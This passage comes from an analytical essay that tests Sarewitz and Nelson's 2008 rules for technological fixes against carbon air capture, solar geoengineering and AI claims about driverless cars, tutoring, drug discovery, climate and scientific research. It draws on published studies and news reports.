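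Sarewitz and Nelson were advising on research and did not promise that air capture would be cheaper than solar power by 2026. Solar also had a long head start. Noema's *The inconvenient truth about carbon capture* counts 60 years from the first solar panels on a satellite to the point where solar beat coal and gas in sunny places. On the same timetable, air capture would be cheap in 2077. Governments also largely ignored the advice for more than a decade, so nobody knows what heavy spending from 2009 would have achieved. The United States did not fund large air-capture hubs until its 2021 infrastructure law, which included billions of dollars for carbon capture (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

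But solar power's head start also counts against the recommendation. In 2008 factories were already making silicon panels that worked the same way on any roof, while air capture had a few prototypes. By the core rule, solar had the stronger claim on research money. It also passes the other rules easily, since a panel generates electricity without burning anything and a meter measures how much.

Sarewitz and Nelson probably went wrong by comparing a single machine with a whole energy system. A solar panel passes the cause–effect rule, but changing an energy system fails it badly because the change involves grids, taxes, oil companies and people's habits. The rules do not specify how large a unit to test, and here that choice largely determines the answer. Markusson and colleagues make the related criticism that the rules depend on problems people can isolate from their surroundings, but do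 not explain who isolates the problem when people disagree about what it is.

Air capture also looks like a less simple fix when its other requirements are counted. A reader who signed as Bart replied to Pielke that capturing carbon dioxide with electricity from coal would, on the figures of the time, emit about as much as it removed. Air capture therefore needs low-carbon energy, even though it was supposed to take priority over developing that energy. The captured gas also has to go somewhere, and plans for carbon pipelines have met local resistance. So even if air capture may not need the cooperation of coal plant owners, it needs that of people who live along the pipeline.

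Somebody also has to pay for carbon capture, and a captured tonne of carbon dioxide gives its buyer no special benefit, whereas parents want a vaccine for their own child and households buy solar panels for the electricity. When Preston visited a capture plant in California during Joe Biden's presidency, federal tax breaks for each tonne had "turbocharged" the American industry (*‘Climate Delusion’ Or Vital Solution?*). Solar manufacturers also got much of their early demand from subsidies, notably in Germany, which gave them a reason to build larger factories and cut costs, but they were selling something people already wanted.

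The three rules contain no test for demand, which researchers on carbon removal have also neglected. Nemet (2018) found that 83% of the emphasis in the innovation literature on these technologies was on supply, and that very few of the articles on air capture dealt with demand. Sarewitz and Nelson misapplied their rules when they passed over solar panels, but even a careful application would have missed the obstacle of demand.

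### Reflecting sunlight

Pielke also used the rules to reject solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for instance with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. In 2009 J. Eric Bickel and Lee Lane estimated that spraying particles would bring benefits worth about 25 times its direct costs, and that whitening clouds at sea would bring about 5,000 times. Pielke (2009), in *Geoengineering Give and Take*, replied that nobody understood the climate well enough for such figures to mean anything. He added that both techniques "comprehensively fail" broader criteria for technological fixes, whereas air capture does not.

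Pielke expanded this argument in his book *The Climate Fix* (2010), where he tests both kinds of technology against the rules in the fifth chapter. In his course notes, *Geoengineering*, Gilligan (2023) asks students how well air capture fits "Sarewitz's criteria" in that chapter. Pielke supported air capture with reservations. In the chapter's opening, reprinted in *The Climate Fix Book Club* (2023), he calls technologies for removing carbon dioxide "unproven and expensive", though far preferable to managing sunlight.

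He went through the rules in January 2022 in *Why I Support a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering Technologies*, an essay republished on the website of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Under the cause–effect rule, he objected that reflecting sunlight would not simply cancel the effects of carbon dioxide and would have other effects that scientists cannot reliably predict. For the assessment rule, he imagined a country that sprays particles shortly before a cold wave like the one that crippled the Texas electricity grid in 2021. Some people would blame the spraying and others ordinary variation, and scientists might produce studies to support both. People who tried to modify the weather in the last century had the same problem and were blamed for bad weather whether or not they had caused it.

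Pielke pointed out that there is no practice planet on which to develop a technical core. He said that air capture and utility-scale batteries already had one. Six years earlier, Almudi and colleagues had given batteries only a medium score on the rule about having a core.

His argument from the assessment rule is the most convincing. The cause–effect argument depends on which problem the technology is supposed to solve, as it did with Weinberg's air conditioners. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo threw particles into the stratosphere and temporarily cooled the Earth, which is good evidence that particles can lower temperatures. But they would not remove the carbon dioxide, which would keep making the oceans more acidic. Nobody has tried the technique on a large scale, so Pielke's verdict remains untested. He acknowledged that this is partly circular, because people oppose using the technology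 while it is poorly understood, and engineers cannot understand it well without using it.

In 2009 Pielke still thought more research on geoengineering was worthwhile. By 2022 he supported an agreement under which governments would stop funding its development and ban outdoor experiments. The rules cannot explain the change, since he thought geoengineering failed them both times. His case for a ban rested on risk and morality, and he compared geoengineering with human cloning and experiments on dangerous viruses. Sarewitz had asked only that governments be honest about the odds that such research would succeed.

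## What do the rules say about claims that AI will solve social problems?

No one seems to have explicitly applied the three rules to AI, so the verdicts below are extrapolated from the 2008 piece. Sarewitz and Nelson might have disputed some of them.

The rules apply to a technology and a problem together, so AI in general neither passes nor fails them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, or match photographs of faces. A minister who asks whether AI can fix the schools hasn't specified which program would fix them, or how. But some claims about AI are specific enough to test.

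### Driverless cars and road deaths

Nader wanted cars that protected bad drivers. A driverless car removes the driver, who might be drunk, tired or on the phone. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

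In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. The cars crashed 68% less often over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figures from September cover 271 million miles. The company says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

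The assessment rule is fairly easy to meet here, since almost everyone wants fewer injuries. Comparing human drivers with driverless cars is harder than counting crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that data on human crashes are easy to get, but data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, also advises caution about the company's method. But insurers have good reason to count crashes properly because they pay for them, and their institute also found a large safety advantage for Waymo.

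Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for anyone to reliably measure a reduction in deaths. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, and probably fewer on the city streets where Waymo does most of its driving. The injury figures make fewer deaths likely, but nobody can yet say how many fewer.

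Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technologies at University College London, doubts that driving is a "solvable" task. Drivers share the road with cyclists, pedestrians and each other, and they settle who goes first partly by custom. Cars sold as autonomous also depend on good maps, decent roads and people who help from a distance. If he is right, much of what makes driving safe lies outside the car, which is an objection under the cause–effect rule. The crash figures weaken this objection, because a company doesn't have to solve driving in general if its cars crash less than people do in the cities where it chooses to run them. But place still matters more than it does for a vaccine. A measles vaccine that works in Phoenix also works in Austin, whereas the insurers' result had an exception in Austin, judging by Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach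 Austin* (2026).

Of the three rules, driverless cars most clearly meet the one about a technical core. Waymo's engineers can replay a crash in simulation, change the software and send the correction to every car, while human drivers learn very little from each other's accidents.

The case is weaker for a whole country. Waymo's cars have driven, in total, less than 0.01 per cent of the miles Americans drive in a year. Many deaths happen on rural roads, where a taxi service would find few customers. Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they now drive in California. A much larger fleet could therefore prevent injuries and still add to traffic. Sweden has less than a quarter of America's road deaths per person, and achieved this largely through lower speeds, better road design and strict drink-driving laws.

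### AI tutors and school learning

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that children would have virtual tutors who could teach any subject, in any language, at whatever pace they needed. Tutoring is a harder test of the rules than driving, because Sarewitz and Nelson themselves used teaching as an example of a problem that research cannot quickly fix.

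Some of the trials are encouraging. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard (2025) had 194 physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor had worked solutions and detailed directions on how to teach, both supplied by the instructors. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. But the comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

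A trial in Turkey is the most useful one for applying the rules. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school pupils practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that offered hints designed by teachers, or without AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, apparently because they had let the chatbot solve the problems for them. Pupils who had used the hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

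Both chatbots used the same underlying model, so whether it helped or harmed pupils depended largely on how teachers had set it up and how pupils used it. The tutor provides explanations but not the pupil's willingness to think before asking, so it only partly meets the cause–effect rule. The trial also illustrates the assessment rule, because a school that looked at practice scores would have bought a product that lowered exam results. None of these trials can resolve Nelson's older worry that the lasting effects of teaching take years to appear.

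AI tutors come closer to meeting the core rule than any reading scheme does. A program behaves much the same way in Lagos and Boston, and its designers can test one version against another, which nobody could do with the unwritten habits of a gifted teacher. But the core is less stable than a vaccine, because the company that supplies the model may replace it before a school has finished evaluating it.

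### AI-designed drugs

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from the Beijing hospital PUMCH, reports that the disease affects about 5 million people, who live for an average of three to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the damage but cannot stop it. The company Insilico Medicine used its software to identify an enzyme involved in the scarring and then generate a molecule to block it, a new drug called rentosertib. Doctors at PUMCH published an early trial of the drug. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval.

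In *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, McTiernan (2026) reports that doctors at 47 centres in China will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo every day for a year, with neither doctors nor patients knowing which. They will compare how fast lung capacity declines in the two groups, measured as the amount of air a patient can forcibly breathe out. In the earlier trial, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3. That trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages a lot.

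This claim fits the rules best of the four, for reasons that have little to do with AI. If rentosertib works, the pill itself contains the link between the disease and the remedy, and patients can take it without using AI. Doctors already agree on how to measure lung capacity. The trial's design resembles the one that led American regulators to approve another drug for the disease in October 2025. AI is an addition to a standardized technical core that chemists and regulators spent decades building.

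The drug may still fail. In *AI Meets IPF*, its account of the earlier trial, Insilico says it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate drug, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. The company also concedes that this speed is worthless if the drugs fail in trials, and that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet succeeded in them. As with the search for an AIDS vaccine, an established core makes research worth pursuing but doesn't guarantee success against a particular disease.

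### Fixing the climate

Altman's 2024 essay also listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace, next to a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. James Temple soon replied in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline that said AI would not "fix" climate change. Temple accepted that AI might help researchers, but objected that countries already have many of the technologies they need and build them too slowly because of cost, politics and local opposition.

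The rules support Temple, mainly because Altman did not name a device. An AI system that finds a better battery material could pass all three, since the material would work inside a cell that engineers already know how to test and improve. Changing a country's energy supply fails the cause–effect rule, for the same reasons it did when Sarewitz and Nelson compared it with air capture. Landowners may still object to a power line that a model designed. People can measure emissions well enough, but they disagree about how much warming would count as a fixed climate and who should pay. AI also adds to demand for power. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that share is growing largely because of AI.

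A vague claim can still do harm. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has consequences even if it is wrong. For example, a government that expects AI to fix the climate later has an excuse to put off an unpopular carbon tax.

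### Solutionism and its critics

Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, argued in 2023 that solutionism lay behind much of the AI boom. That February, Altman had suggested AI medical advisers for people who can't afford care. Such an adviser might well detect an illness early, but the patient could still be unable to pay for the operation she needs. In that case, the link between the problem and its solution lies mostly in the insurance system.

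Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, describe conversations in which someone points to a real need, such as cheaper health advice, and treats a critic of the product as indifferent to that need. They reply that a real problem doesn't make the proposed solution effective or worth its drawbacks. Data & Society (2024), a research institute in New York, advised policy makers to ask which problem a technology can solve, since many technologies are poorly suited to complex social problems and can make them worse. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted officials to ask a similar question. Bender and Muldowney are much more hostile to AI than the rules require, and they reject the search for responsible uses as an untenable middle ground. The rules don't support that rejection, because a driverless car or a lung drug may pass them regardless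 of what one thinks of the companies that make chatbots.

Other critics care more about who decides. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) warned that treating ethical problems as design flaws leaves them to technical experts rather than democratic decision. Sarewitz had made a similar argument in a 2015 *Nature* piece, mostly about gene editing, where he wrote that weighing the risks and benefits of gene editing and AI is a political task, not an academic one. This argument is consistent with the 2008 rules. An official can use the rules to judge whether driverless taxis would reduce crashes, but crash statistics can't settle whether a city should accept emptier cars, more traffic and fewer jobs for taxi drivers in exchange. That is a question for the city's voters.

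Some optimists take the obstacles seriously. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He acknowledged that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that people and laws slow things down. But he thought clinical trials take so long largely because most drugs work only weakly, so a much more effective drug would need a shorter trial. He was less confident about poverty and inequality, and less confident still about peace and democracy, which is roughly the order the rules would predict.

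Scientists share some of this hope. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and OpenAI employs or pays the three people who ran the study, so the figure probably overstates the enthusiasm of scientists in general. Liao and colleagues also warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks stay slow.

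### Can AI turn a skill into a product?

The rules date from 2008, when computers had learned from examples to filter spam and read handwritten cheques, but not to drive passengers around a city. The surgeons and teachers Nelson described relied on skills that nobody could put into words. A modern AI system can learn such a skill from examples without anyone writing it down, and a company can then copy the system as easily as any other file. If that works for teaching or diagnosis, problems that failed the cause–effect and core rules in 2008 may eventually pass them.

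Driving is the best evidence for this objection. In 2008 an official who wanted safer drivers would have had to rely on training, policing and advertising, all of which work through people. Now engineers can build the driver's skill into a product, which they can test and improve. Tutoring is a more modest example. In a trial that Stanford researchers reported in 2024, about 900 human tutors worked with 1,800 American pupils, and some of the tutors had software that suggested what an expert might say next. Pupils whose tutors had the software were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was largest, at about 9 points, for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, as one would expect if the software supplied some of the skill those tutors lacked.

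AI that copies a human skill also copies its mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its maker's tests but did far worse in hospitals, where it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It had partly learned to recognise cases that doctors had already spotted, which doesn't help them find the others.

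Hospitals found the fault because they could check each prediction against what happened to the patient, but many skills can't be checked this way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

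If they are right, the objection succeeds for only two of the three rules. Developers can train a system most easily when they can tell good results from bad ones, so AI will advance fastest on problems that already meet the assessment rule. AI can put a skill into a product and give researchers a technical core to improve, but it cannot make parents and teachers agree on what a good education is. Progress on other problems may catch up somewhat as models improve, since some open-ended work is hard to judge only because judging it takes an expert's time, but a better model won't resolve disagreements about the goal itself.

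Science is a good place to look for the next difficulty because scientists have adopted AI quickly and mostly agree about what counts as a discovery. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Participants came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

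The backlog may be less of a problem if the extra hypotheses are poor, and Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't examine their quality. But the pattern makes sense, because a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, while someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system. James Zou of Stanford, who has built fully virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that machines in physical laboratories can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

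Nelson thought that progress depended on trials that gave clear results, and that good ideas alone were never enough. The survey suggests that AI has so far increased the supply of ideas faster than the capacity to test them. With rentosertib, for example, doctors who want to know how much lung capacity patients lose in a year will have to follow them for about a year, even if Amodei is right that a strong drug shows its effect quickly.

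Kapoor and colleagues object to ending the discussion at the bottleneck. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. Simulation is a technical problem that AI may help with, but changing how regulators weigh evidence and how hospitals recruit patients depends on what Nelson called social technology, the know-how he thought advanced most slowly.
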